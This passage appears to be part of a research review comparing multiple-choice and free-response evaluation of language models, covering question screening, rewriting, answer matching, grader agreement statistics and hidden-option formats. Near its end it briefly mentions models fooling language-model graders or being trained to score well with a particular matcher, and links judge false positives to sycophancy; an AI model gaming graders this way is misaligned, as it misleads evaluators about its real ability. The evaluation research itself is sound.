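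Text rules take little effort to apply and anyone can repeat them exactly, but they wrongly discard some usable questions and keep some unsuitable ones. They would discard both the bladder question and the one about Z12 × Z8, and Raman and colleagues concede that they probably lost usable questions. The rules would keep "What is a common cause of headaches?", which has many right answers. The paper describes the second rule as removing every stem that doesn't end with a period or question mark, but the printed code removes only stems that end with a letter, so an unfinished stem that ends with a colon would pass.

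Raman and colleagues applied one more filter because they graded free answers with a program instead of a language model. They ran the program on the recorded answers and compared the formats only on questions whose recorded answer it could process. The program was built for numbers and formulas, so the filter favours quantitative questions.

Chandak and colleagues had people make the final decision on which questions to keep. For MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 first rated about 12,000 questions, using a prompt modelled on that of Myrzakhan and colleagues but with a stricter threshold of 8. About 5,500 passed, and the researchers drew 800 of them, balanced across subjects. Two of the researchers then rated from 1 to 5 whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept the 493 questions that both had rated at least 4 on both points.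 For GPQA-Diamond, they skipped the automatic step, rated all 198 questions and kept 126.

Liu and colleagues filtered questions with two language-model prompts. With the first, the model rejected stems that were subjective, negative, incomplete or too vague. With the second, it listed every correct answer a reader could give without the options, and rejected the question if any two answers differed in meaning.

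| Screen | Who or what decides | Questions before | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myrzakhan and colleagues, MMLU | GPT-4 | 14,042 | 7,784 | 55% |
| Raman and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | Text rules | 12,032 | 7,130 | 59% |
| Liu and colleagues, MMLU-Pro sample | Language model, two prompts | 1,000 | 489 | 49% |
| Chandak and colleagues, MMLU-Pro, automatic step | DeepSeek-V3 | about 12,000 | about 5,500 | 46% |
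| Chandak and colleagues, MMLU-Pro, human step | Two people | 800 | 493 | 62% |
| Chandak and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | Two people | 198 | 126 | 64% |

If people approved 62% of the 5,500 questions that DeepSeek-V3 accepted, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro would remain. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the balanced sample had a smaller share of quantitative questions than the full 5,500, and people tend to approve those.

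Human review also suggests that automatic screening lets through far more unsuitable questions than its users report. Chandak and colleagues' raters rejected 38% of the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had rated 8 or higher, while Liu and colleagues found false positive rates of only 4% on MMLU-Pro and 2% on MMMU when they checked a sample of their own results. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Chandak and colleagues told their raters to mark a question down when the expected form of the answer was unclear. The raters also weren't experts in every field, and some questions needed an expert to judge whether a second answer was possible. Still, a gap this large suggests that the researchers disagree about what counts as suitable, as well as about individual questions.

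Human screening is slow but possible. On MMLU-Pro, each rater spent about a minute per question, including the time to grade one response, so checking the whole benchmark would take about 200 hours per rater. On GPQA-Diamond, raters spent five minutes per question, with four responses to grade.

### A screened test covers different subjects

Numerical questions usually have one correct answer, so they pass screening more often than questions about interpretation. Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's ratings favoured mathematics, engineering, physics and chemistry, so they balanced their sample afterwards. The human ratings then shifted the balance again, and considerably fewer law, psychology and history questions remained. Liu and colleagues' second prompt builds in this preference by telling the model to conclude at once that a question doesn't depend on its options if it requires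 a calculation.

Raman and colleagues, by contrast, report that their text rules did not systematically remove reasoning subjects from MMLU while sparing those that mainly test recall. The two findings are compatible because their chart covers only questions that had already passed GPT-4's screening, and their rules check how a stem is worded, not whether its answer is unique. The later requirement that a program can process the answer may have restored the lean toward quantitative questions.

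This shift makes it misleading to compare a free-response score on the remaining questions with the published multiple-choice score. Suppose a test is half science and half humanities, and a model scores 80% on science and 60% on humanities in either format. Its overall score is 70%. If screening keeps 80% of the science questions and 20% of the humanities questions, the new test is four-fifths science and the model scores 76%. If removing the options instead lowered its score on the new test by 6 points, it would still score 70%, and the comparison would not show the loss.

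Selecting questions for one property can also affect others. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions for writing flaws, compares HellaSwag with the cleaned-up GoldenSwag. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, as intended, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. Since GoldenSwag only removes questions, the cleaning must have removed a smaller proportion of the questions with mismatched grammar than of the rest.

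A fair comparison gives the model the same surviving questions in both formats, as Myrzakhan, Raman, Chandak and their colleagues all do. It removes the effect of the changed subjects, but not that of unsuitable questions that slipped through. A model may get these right with options and wrong without them, even if it knows the material. If a share u of the questions is unsuitable, they add

u × (accuracy on them with options − accuracy on them without)

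to the gap between the formats. If 5% of the questions are unsuitable and the model goes from 90% to 0% on them, they add 4.5 points.

HellaSwag shows how much this can matter. GPT-4 scored 91% on the screened HellaSwag questions with options and 24% without. Its average loss across all nine benchmarks was 27.4 points, or 22.5 excluding HellaSwag. Even 22.5 may be too high, because it includes a 35-point loss on PIQA, which asks how to achieve an everyday physical goal that people can often achieve in several ways.

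Unsuitable questions may also affect rankings, although Chandak and colleagues suggest that screening matters less for ranking models because these questions can be treated as noise. When they removed the options from all of MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the ranking, but they did not drop that way on the screened questions. The two sets also differ in size and subjects, so unsuitable questions are only one possible cause.

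### Rewriting by type of answer

Liu and colleagues developed ReVeL to convert questions that screening would discard. It sorts questions by the kind of answer they need and rewrites each type so that a program can grade as many as possible:

- For a numerical answer, the rewritten question names the unit and the order of the values. The answer to a question about a refrigerator's efficiency and power consumption becomes "4.87, 30.8".
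- For a short keyword, a language model lists acceptable variants. For the maker of a car in a picture, these are BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke and BMW AG.
- For a longer factual answer, the model turns the stem into a full question, and a language model grades the response against the recorded answer.
- For a question that can't do without its options, each option becomes a statement, and the test taker labels every statement true or false.

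A text rule picks out the numerical questions, and a language model sorts the rest. The table shows the resulting split for four benchmarks. The EMMA questions here cover physics and chemistry and include images, and the MME-RealWorld questions use detailed real-life pictures.

| Benchmark | Number | Keyword | Longer answer | True/false list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
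| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 17.0% | 18.2% |
| MME-RealWorld | 3.3% | 55.7% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 19.9% |

This avoids most of the content shift because every question stays in the test. Fixed rules can grade between 72% and 96% of the questions. Liu and colleagues checked 600 responses by hand and found that this mixed procedure graded 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model grading everything. On MMMU, it did slightly worse than the language model, 96.0% against 97.3%. Most errors came from answers that people can write in many ways, such as a range of numbers.

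The true/false lists are called free response, but the model still sees every option and could pick one and reject the rest, as in the grouped yes/no tests. Most models did not do this. On MMMU-Pro, between 63% and 86% of their wrong answers marked more than one statement as true. Part of the drop in score on these items therefore comes from a tendency to answer "true", which also affects separate yes/no questions.

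### What rewriting can change

Rewriting can give away part of the answer. ReVeL turns the unfinished sentence about Goya into a question about what professional position he held at the time, and the answer is court painter to the king of Spain. The new wording rules out two of the original distractors, political exile in England and studying antiquity in Rome. In another example, the original question asks what is true about the geometry of a molecule, and the correct answer is that both carbon atoms and both oxygen atoms lie in the same plane. The rewritten question asks how those four atoms are arranged, so the test taker no longer has to work out which atoms matter.

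Rewriting a question can also preserve its mistakes. In the paper, both versions of the refrigerator question put the evaporator, the cold side of the machine, at 212°C. The refrigerant can't be a liquid at that temperature, and the recorded answer fits −12°C, so the minus sign has probably turned into a 2. Someone who suspects this can confirm it with the original question, because −12°C leads to one of the listed options, but the rewritten question has no options to check against.

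Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting and rewriting may introduce errors. Their 98.5% figure measures the grading, not whether the new questions still test the same thing. Error rates from other kinds of rewriting give a rough idea of the risk. *RePro* (2026) examines methods that automatically rewrite mathematics problems. For two of these methods, the new reference answer was correct for about 90% of easy problems but only 75 to 80% of hard ones. Converting a multiple-choice question should be safer because the answer stays the same. But the pattern suggests that reviewers should check difficult questions most carefully, which also matter most for comparing strong models.

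*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) began with 4,989 questions from Arabic medical exams, removed those with features such as "all of the above", and used a language model to help turn the rest into standalone questions. This left 940 questions, or 19%. GPT-4's screening kept 55% of MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, so the share kept seems to depend at least as much on the strictness of the screen as on the subject.

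Screening rules based on wording also work poorly for medical exams. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and Liu and colleagues' screening prompt treats "best" and "most likely" as signs of subjective judgement, even though doctors may agree on a single answer. A screen for medical questions would have to separate those with an agreed answer from those where "best" only means the best of the four options listed.

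### How far scores fall on rewritten questions

Liu and colleagues report that multiple choice inflates scores by up to 20 points compared with the rewritten questions. The table shows some of their results and the gain that the know-or-guess formula predicts from blind guessing, assuming four options per question for MMMU and ten for MMLU-Pro.

| Model | MMMU, options | MMMU, rewritten | Gap | Predicted from guessing | MMLU-Pro, options | MMLU-Pro, rewritten | Gap | Predicted from guessing |
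|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 59.5% | 19.8 | 10.1 | 84.6% | 67.6% | 17.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 56.1% | 15.5 | 11.0 | 81.2% | 67.1% | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 57.7% | 11.9 | 10.6 | 78.3% | 63.8% | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.0% | 32.1% | 27.9 | 17.0 | 55.3% | 39.0% | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9% | 31.9% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 49.1% | 39.0% | 10.1 | 6.1 |

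The proprietary models stayed within the limit of 20 points, but not all the open ones did. InternVL3-8B lost almost 28 points on MMMU. Blind guessing could account for most of the gap on MMMU, and nearly all of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU-Pro, it accounts for only about a quarter of the gap for the three proprietary models. The rest could come from elimination, options that hint at the method or the form of the answer, or faults in the rewritten questions.

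The conversion method also affects the size of the gap. When Liu and colleagues removed the options from screened MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.8 points lower than with options, compared with 10.1 points lower on the rewritten questions. On MMMU the gaps were 30.2 and 20.0 points. The two sets contain different questions, but the rewritten ones also specify which unit or format to use, and a fifth of them still show the options. A single figure for how much multiple choice inflates scores is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the conversion.

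Adding options to questions written without them avoids the problem of option dependence. Liu and colleagues did this with SimpleQA, whose questions were meant to have a single indisputable answer. They added five plausible distractors to each question, and the models' scores rose by more than blind guessing among six options would explain. At least part of the advantage of multiple choice therefore doesn't come from questions becoming vague when their options are removed.

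### Training on rewritten questions

Multiple-choice questions are also used for training, because a program can check the answers and reward the model. But a model that guesses right after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly. Liu and colleagues converted about 20,000 questions from two training sets, ViRL and Mixed-R1, and used them to train two Qwen2.5-VL models by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on the four benchmarks after training on versions of the ViRL set, which supplied about 5,000 of the questions.

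| Training questions | 3B model, options | 3B model, rewritten | 7B model, options | 7B model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice and ViRL's own open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Rewritten and ViRL's own open questions | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

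Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores by about 4 points but lowered scores on the rewritten questions. Training on the rewritten questions raised scores on them by 6.7 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger. It also raised multiple-choice scores almost as much as multiple-choice training did, though the larger model ended one point behind. Training on the Mixed-R1 questions produced similar gains on rewritten questions, of 7.7 and 3.9 points.

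Some of this improvement may come from practice with the format. The smaller model gained 12.9 points on EMMA, where half the rewritten questions are true/false lists, and only 4 to 5 points on each of the other benchmarks. The same pipeline produced the training and test questions, so a model could learn, for example, that usually only one statement in a list is true. Testing the trained models on questions that people wrote as free response would show how much of the gain carries over.

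Guo and colleagues object to converting questions for training because it discards the distractors. Experts often write these to match common misconceptions, so a model that chooses one and gets no reward learns something specific. They also warn that rewriting can change a question's meaning or introduce false information. Their alternative keeps the options and repeatedly replaces weak distractors with more tempting ones. Training on the revised questions raised two models' average accuracy on four medical benchmarks by 3.2 and 3.3 points compared with training on the originals. But those benchmarks also offer fixed options, so the result doesn't show whether the models became better at answering without them.

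For new benchmarks, Raman and colleagues advise writing stems that don't refer to the options and defining a standard free-form answer for each. Chandak and colleagues think it may be easier to write specific questions, or to list several reference answers where more than one is correct, than to write better distractors.

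## Free answers graded against a reference: answer matching on MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Answer matching uses a second language model, the matcher, to mark free answers. The model under test sees the question without any options and writes an answer. The matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference. If the question comes from a multiple-choice benchmark, the reference is the text of the correct option. Comparing exact text would reject "the urinary bladder" when the reference is "bladder". People can handle such differences, but they take too long to mark thousands of responses for every new model.

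Chandak and colleagues, who argue that this method should replace multiple choice, give the matcher several rules. A response must contain all the information in the reference, in any wording. It may be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. A number may differ from the reference by less than 1%. The matcher should judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

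The chance rate is close to 0, unless the stem itself leaves only a few possible answers.

### Why matching is usually easier than judging

A judge without a reference has to decide whether a response is correct from the question and response alone, so grading an organic chemistry answer requires knowledge of organic chemistry. A matcher is also given the reference answer, so it only has to recognise that "acetone" and "propan-2-one" are the same compound, or that 90 minutes is an hour and a half. This difference matters most when grading the strongest models, because there is no stronger model to judge them.

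To support this, Chandak and colleagues argue that someone who can judge any single answer can also solve multiple-choice items by judging each option in turn. The reverse isn't true, because picking from a list relies on the guarantee that one option is right. If a question has only one correct answer, someone who can produce it can also judge any response by comparing the two.

Judging without a reference is therefore no harder than answering in such cases, but it may be nearly as hard. When Chandak and colleagues had Qwen models judge the options one at a time, the models were about as accurate as when they gave free answers, and far less accurate than on multiple choice.

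Matching loses this advantage when many different answers are correct. Suppose a question asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. A program can quickly check any graph for a loop, but a matcher would have to determine whether the response and the reference are the same graph drawn or labelled differently, a problem known as graph isomorphism. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard. Nobody has proved that, but no known method solves every case quickly. Even a perfect matcher would reject a correct graph that differs from the reference.

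A single reference also can't represent every good translation, summary, proof or computer program. Chandak and colleagues suggest running the program instead, or having a judge score the response against a list of criteria.

### Scott's pi

To test a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with verdicts they trust. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a grader that marks everything as correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

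π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If one grader marks a share p of the responses as correct and the other a share q, their average is m = (p + q)/2, and the expected agreement is

m² + (1 − m)²

Suppose a person marks 60 of 100 responses as correct, a program marks 70 as correct, and they give the same verdict on 80. The average share marked correct is 0.65, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. Scott's pi is (0.80 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or 0.56. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the person marks 70 responses as correct and the program marks all 100 as correct, they agree on 70%, but Scott's pi is −0.18.

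### Mathematics questions with a known right answer

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The answers are numbers and formulas, so a rule-based program called Math-Verify can mark free responses reliably. The problems also have a multiple-choice version. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, answer the problems, and they compared the results of several grading methods with those of Math-Verify.

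| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the response to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters matches the response to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the response without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option alone | 0.43 |
| The tested model answers in ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The tested model's likeliest option text counts as its answer | 0.07 |

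Without the reference, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 was a much worse grader than the Qwen3 model, which had the reference and is about 400 times smaller. The method in the last row gives the model no chance to reason. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable option as the answer.

Two methods can give the same average score and still disagree about many questions. When the model judged each option alone, its score was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the verdicts agreed on only about 72% of the questions, as implied by a pi of 0.43 when both scores are near one half. The scores were close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

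With ordinary multiple choice, false positives and false negatives did not cancel out. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but had answered wrongly without options. Together with the pi of 0.26, this implies that the two formats disagreed on about a third of the questions and that the model scored roughly 76% with options. If blind guessing among four options had been the only difference between the formats, the score would have been 64% and pi about 0.75.

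The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice. The matchers, the judge and Math-Verify all graded the same written responses, while the model had to answer again for the multiple-choice test. A model's answers vary between runs, so even a second set of free responses wouldn't agree perfectly with the first. But random variation alone wouldn't produce disagreements so strongly in one direction.

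### Human grading on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

Most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have answers in words, which a rule-based program can't mark reliably, so Chandak and colleagues marked responses by hand. They split 800 MMLU-Pro questions evenly among GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, and gave each model all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, for another 792 responses. Two of the researchers independently compared every response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They measured agreement only on the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered suitable for free response.

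Large recent matchers, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed less well with the human grader, and both ordinary multiple choice and judging each option separately did worse still.

The judges' errors were mostly false positives, in which they marked a wrong answer as correct. These made up more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek-V3 and by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that judges often accept responses that look right on the surface, and they see a possible link to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users.

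Such errors raise scores in the same way as lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then

a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

If r is 0, this is the know-or-guess formula with f in place of 1/k. If 80% of DeepSeek-V3's errors as a judge on MATH were also false positives, its pi of 0.72 would mean that it accepted nearly a quarter of the wrong answers. A benchmark that replaced four-option questions with free answers graded by such a judge would therefore award about as many undeserved points as blind guessing did.

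The human verdicts favour matching because the researchers weren't experts in every subject and could only compare the responses with the references. When a reference is wrong or omits a valid answer, the human and the matcher will both reject a correct response, and this counts as agreement. A judge without a reference might accept the response, which would then count as a false positive even though it is correct. Restricting the comparison to questions with one correct answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove wrong references. It also excludes many of the questions that are hardest to mark, so agreement on an unscreened benchmark would probably be lower.

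*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders, gives independent evidence that a reference helps. Models mark answers to reasoning problems with and without the reference. These are the results for five Llama models.

| Grader | Correct verdicts with reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
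| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The reference helped every model except the smallest. But Llama 4 Scout, which agreed best with the human graders in Chandak and colleagues' study, still gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The two small Llama 3.2 models were poor graders even with the reference, so the success of a 1.7-billion-parameter matcher on MATH doesn't mean that every small model can grade well. Chandak and colleagues think answer matching has become reliable enough only recently, although models from 2023 could attempt it.

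### Free-response scores on GPQA-Diamond

On the 126 suitable GPQA-Diamond questions, models scored over 20 points lower in free response than in multiple choice. The best model that Chandak and colleagues tested in mid-2025 scored about 60% in free response. Blind guessing among four options on the questions it missed would add only 10 points, so at least half of its drop must have another cause.

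OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96% for its new model on GPQA Diamond. The 36-point gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the format, because the models are more than a year apart and the lower score comes from a selected part of the benchmark. A model that scores 96% with answer options may also do very well without them.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) provides a better comparison. It gave 18 recent models GPQA-Diamond questions without the options. Five language models from different developers graded the responses against the reference answers by majority vote. No model graded its own responses, and ties counted as wrong. For the 11 models with results in both formats, the best score fell from 91% to 77% and the average from 66% to 51%.

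Guessing seems to matter much less for the best model than for the average one. The know-or-guess formula predicts a gap of about 6 points for the best model, which has a free-response score of 77%, and about 12 points for the average, which is 51%. Fewer lucky guesses could therefore explain most of the average 15-point fall, but less than half of the best model's 14-point fall.

On about 13% of the free-response questions, all 18 models failed, but this happened on almost no questions in multiple choice. Guessing explains part of the difference. If none of the 18 models knew the answer and each guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. The questions that every model failed without options may be very hard, but some may instead have wrong reference answers or stems that can't be answered without the options.

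These scores are provisional because only 79 of 130 questions had usable answers from all 18 models. On the other 51, at least one model refused or ran out of space. Those questions were harder, so including them would probably lower the free-response scores. But any questions in the sample that depend on their answer options would make the format effect look too large.

The increase from 60% to 77% in about a year suggests that models now have less room to improve on free-response questions too, though the two figures also come from different questions and graders.

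### Does free response always lower scores?

Other recent comparisons mostly find lower scores without options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models the same 150 questions about the news in both formats. The models averaged 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grader. Blind guessing would account for about 6 points of the 16- or 17-point difference. The models could also search, and the options may have helped them when a search found only part of the answer.

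Results were more erratic on questions about pictures. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL fell from 86.8% to 30.3% on the A-OKVQA benchmark when the answer options were removed. Four other models scored between 67% and 81% with options, and all fell to between 32% and 35% without them. When models of such different strength get nearly the same score, the limit may lie in the questions or the grading. Many of the questions may have several good answers, only one of which is in the reference. On another benchmark in the same study, LLaVA-1.5 gained 8 points without options.

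*ClinEdge* (2026), a test based on difficult cases from real patients, found that neither format was consistently easier for models. Seven models answered six clinical cases in both formats, with the same patient, images and clinical question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed in one format and failed in the other. It passed only in free response 10 times and only in multiple choice 6 times, a difference that could easily be chance. One case about the cervical spine produced six of the 10, and without it the count would have been 6 to 4 in favor of multiple choice. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the format changes a verdict in medicine, but the results suggest that a list of tempting wrong answers can mislead a model as well as help it.

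### Changes in the rankings

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed models' rankings as well as their scores. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its reasoning model R1 fell considerably in the ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, and the researchers suggest that this is because companies optimise these models for conversation, where users expect free answers.

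Some of the changes were statistically significant, but many of the smaller ones may be noise. A score near 60% has a standard error of more than 4 points with 126 questions, and still about 2 points with the 493 MMLU-Pro questions.

In the news study, by contrast, the ranking of the six chatbots stayed the same. The effect on rankings may depend on how different the tested models are, as well as on the subject. Correcting multiple-choice scores by a fixed number of points won't reliably produce the free-response ranking.

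### What matching costs

Chandak and colleagues calculated the total cost of testing 17 models on both benchmarks and found that answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, even though matching adds a call to a second model for every response. Matching with Llama 4 Scout cost less.

The saving comes from shorter responses, since every model tested wrote more when it saw the options. Models typically solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one. In one MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of nitrogen gas, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, didn't find it among the options and chose 3.2 as the nearest. Without options, it stopped after the calculation. Both answers were wrong because the question asked for the total entropy change of the gas and its surroundings, which is 0.

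This comparison applies to models that write out their reasoning. A multiple-choice test that requires only a letter as the answer would be much cheaper. The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing suitable questions, which happens only once, while the cost of running models recurs with every test.

### Where to draw the line between right and wrong

Many free responses are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so the score depends on how strict the grader is. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial understanding of video, GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions in free form, and a grader gave each response 2 points if it matched the reference, 1 if it was partly right and 0 otherwise. It found 45.0% of the responses fully correct and another 20% partly right. GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Giving half credit for partly right responses would raise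 the free-response score from 45.0% to about 55%, and giving full credit would raise it to about 65%.

The threshold had a similar effect in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), another study of video questions. Its grader rated each response from 0 to 100, and a response counted as correct if it scored 80 or more. The gap between the formats grew steadily as the threshold rose. Multiple choice gave higher scores in every condition at thresholds of 60 or more, but at 50, free answers scored higher in one condition. A gap between formats is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report their threshold, and preferably the results at several others.

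Graders need an explicit rule for responses that contain more than one answer. Chandak and colleagues' prompt accepts extra answers as long as the response covers everything in the reference. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) allows credit if any part of a long response contains the right information. Both rules avoid penalising long responses, but they may also give credit to responses that don't commit to one answer. Requiring one clearly marked final answer would remove much of this ambiguity. Chandak and colleagues did this for reasoning models and graded only the text inside the answer field.

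When a question has several correct answers, the grader needs all of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave its grader the full set of correct answers to such questions and compared its verdicts with a person's. The grader and the person agreed on 99.3% of these responses, and on 98.0% of responses to questions with one correct answer. This suggests that a model can grade reliably against a complete list of answers, though writing that list is harder than writing a single reference.

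### When the grader disagrees with the reference

A matcher is supposed to follow the reference even if it would have answered differently. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by giving graders references that conflicted with their own knowledge, and the graders often failed to follow them. Such conflicts should be much rarer in an ordinary benchmark, occurring mainly where the reference is wrong or disputed. A grader that overrides a wrong reference may reach the right verdict, but its marking then depends on its own knowledge, which the reference was meant to prevent.

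*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) provides a less artificial case. It reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference treated this as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film, but the tested model replied that the boy and girl characters have no names. The grader relied on its own knowledge and accepted this reply, even though it didn't match the reference. The ambiguous question is at least as much to blame as the grader. One error in 30 is also compatible with a true error rate above 10%, so the sample is too small to show that errors are rare.

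A grader can also create its own reference by answering the question first. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that graders using this method did best on questions they could answer themselves. When a grader was confident in a wrong answer, it penalised correct responses. This method may help when no reference is available, but it doesn't replace a verified reference.

### Longer answers and a second grader

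Near-human agreement on short answers doesn't extend to long ones. In the study of warm and empathetic models, GPT-4o marked 235 often wordy responses against references and agreed with one human rater on 90.2% and with another on 86.0%. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, with answers of a paragraph or more. Graders compared two responses using an expert-checked reference and decided which was better or whether they were equally good. People were right about 80% of the time, while the best of 17 automatic methods, OpenAI's o1-mini, was right 61% of the time.

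Unlike answer matching, the task Fan and colleagues set was to compare two responses, chosen to be similar in quality. The models' main weakness, that they hardly ever called two responses equal, was also specific to this task. Even the best recognised only 9% of the ties in English and 15% in Chinese. Still, a long answer can contain some of the reference's points, omit others and add errors, so a single verdict on whether it matches becomes less meaningful.

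In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested how much results depend on the choice of grader. Their benchmark has 321 questions from Japanese financial exams, of which 128 need a written answer. For short answers, the grader accepts equivalent forms, such as "18 months" for "1 year and 6 months", and requires every blank to be right. It gives partial credit for longer forms and essays. The researchers graded 12 models' responses with GPT-5.1 and then again with Claude Opus 5.5.

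Replacing the grader changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points and did not change the ranking. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.94, but the graders gave different marks to 23% of individual responses.

The 23% disagreement could all have come from the 41 forms and essays among the 128 questions, where two graders can easily differ by a point or two, so it doesn't mean the graders disagreed that often about whether a short answer was right. The overall scores make the graders look slightly more consistent than they were, because about two-fifths of the weight comes from multiple-choice questions, which neither grader needed to interpret.

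Chandak and colleagues got a similar result with three matchers. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B moved a few models in the ranking, but none of the changes was significant. They also saw no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers, a known problem with judges that have no reference. For a public leaderboard, they recommend keeping one openly available matcher, so that others can repeat the marking after a company withdraws its older models.

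Two graders that agree may share the same mistakes, so a second model can't replace a human check. A sample of human verdicts is most informative if it includes both accepted and rejected responses from each tested model, because a grader that is more lenient with some models distorts the ranking. Researchers can also limit the grader's role, as in *AutoVerifier* (2026), which applies checks written in code first and leaves only the remaining cases to a language model. The paper tests this method on *VerifyBench*, a harder version of *VerifyBench*, and two other grader benchmarks that cover scientific answers and general model outputs.

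Language models used as graders can also be fooled into accepting answers that deserve no credit. Chandak and colleagues did not test their matchers against models that try to fool them, or against models trained to score well with a particular matcher. They expect fooling a grader to become harder as graders improve. Until then, they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-response one, because a model that does well only when a language model grades it should be treated with suspicion.

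## Showing the options only after the model has reasoned

Free response removes the options, but a person or program then has to interpret the written answers. A two-stage format keeps the simple grading by letter. The model first gets the question without the options, reasons about it and writes an answer. It then gets the options and picks one, with its earlier reasoning still in the conversation. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) introduced this format in *STEER*, a test of economic rationality, and called it "hidden".

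Withholding the options until the model has reasoned is meant to stop it from working backwards from them. Suppose a question asks which number satisfies x³ + x = 1,342, and the options are 9, 10, 11 and 12. A model that sees the options can try each one and find that only 11 fits. If it has to reason before seeing them, it must find 11 by itself and then use the list only to report its answer.

A model whose result isn't listed still has to pick an option, so it can still guess blindly, and the chance rate stays at 1/k. The format also helps little with option-dependent items, because their stems give the model too little to reason about until the options appear.

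### Measuring what the options add

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with the options shown from the start, never, or only after the model had reasoned. Open models answered up to 5,000 questions from most of the benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o answered up to 1,000. The researchers removed the options from benchmarks that were originally multiple choice, after filtering out unsuitable stems. For benchmarks that were originally free response, such as GSM8K and MATH, they used existing multiple-choice versions whose distractors were wrong answers from 60 open models.

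Models with more than roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. The paper reports an even larger difference for reasoning models, but that can't be true of o3, which scored 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

Raman and colleagues subtract the part of the gap that blind guessing would explain and call the remainder exploitation:

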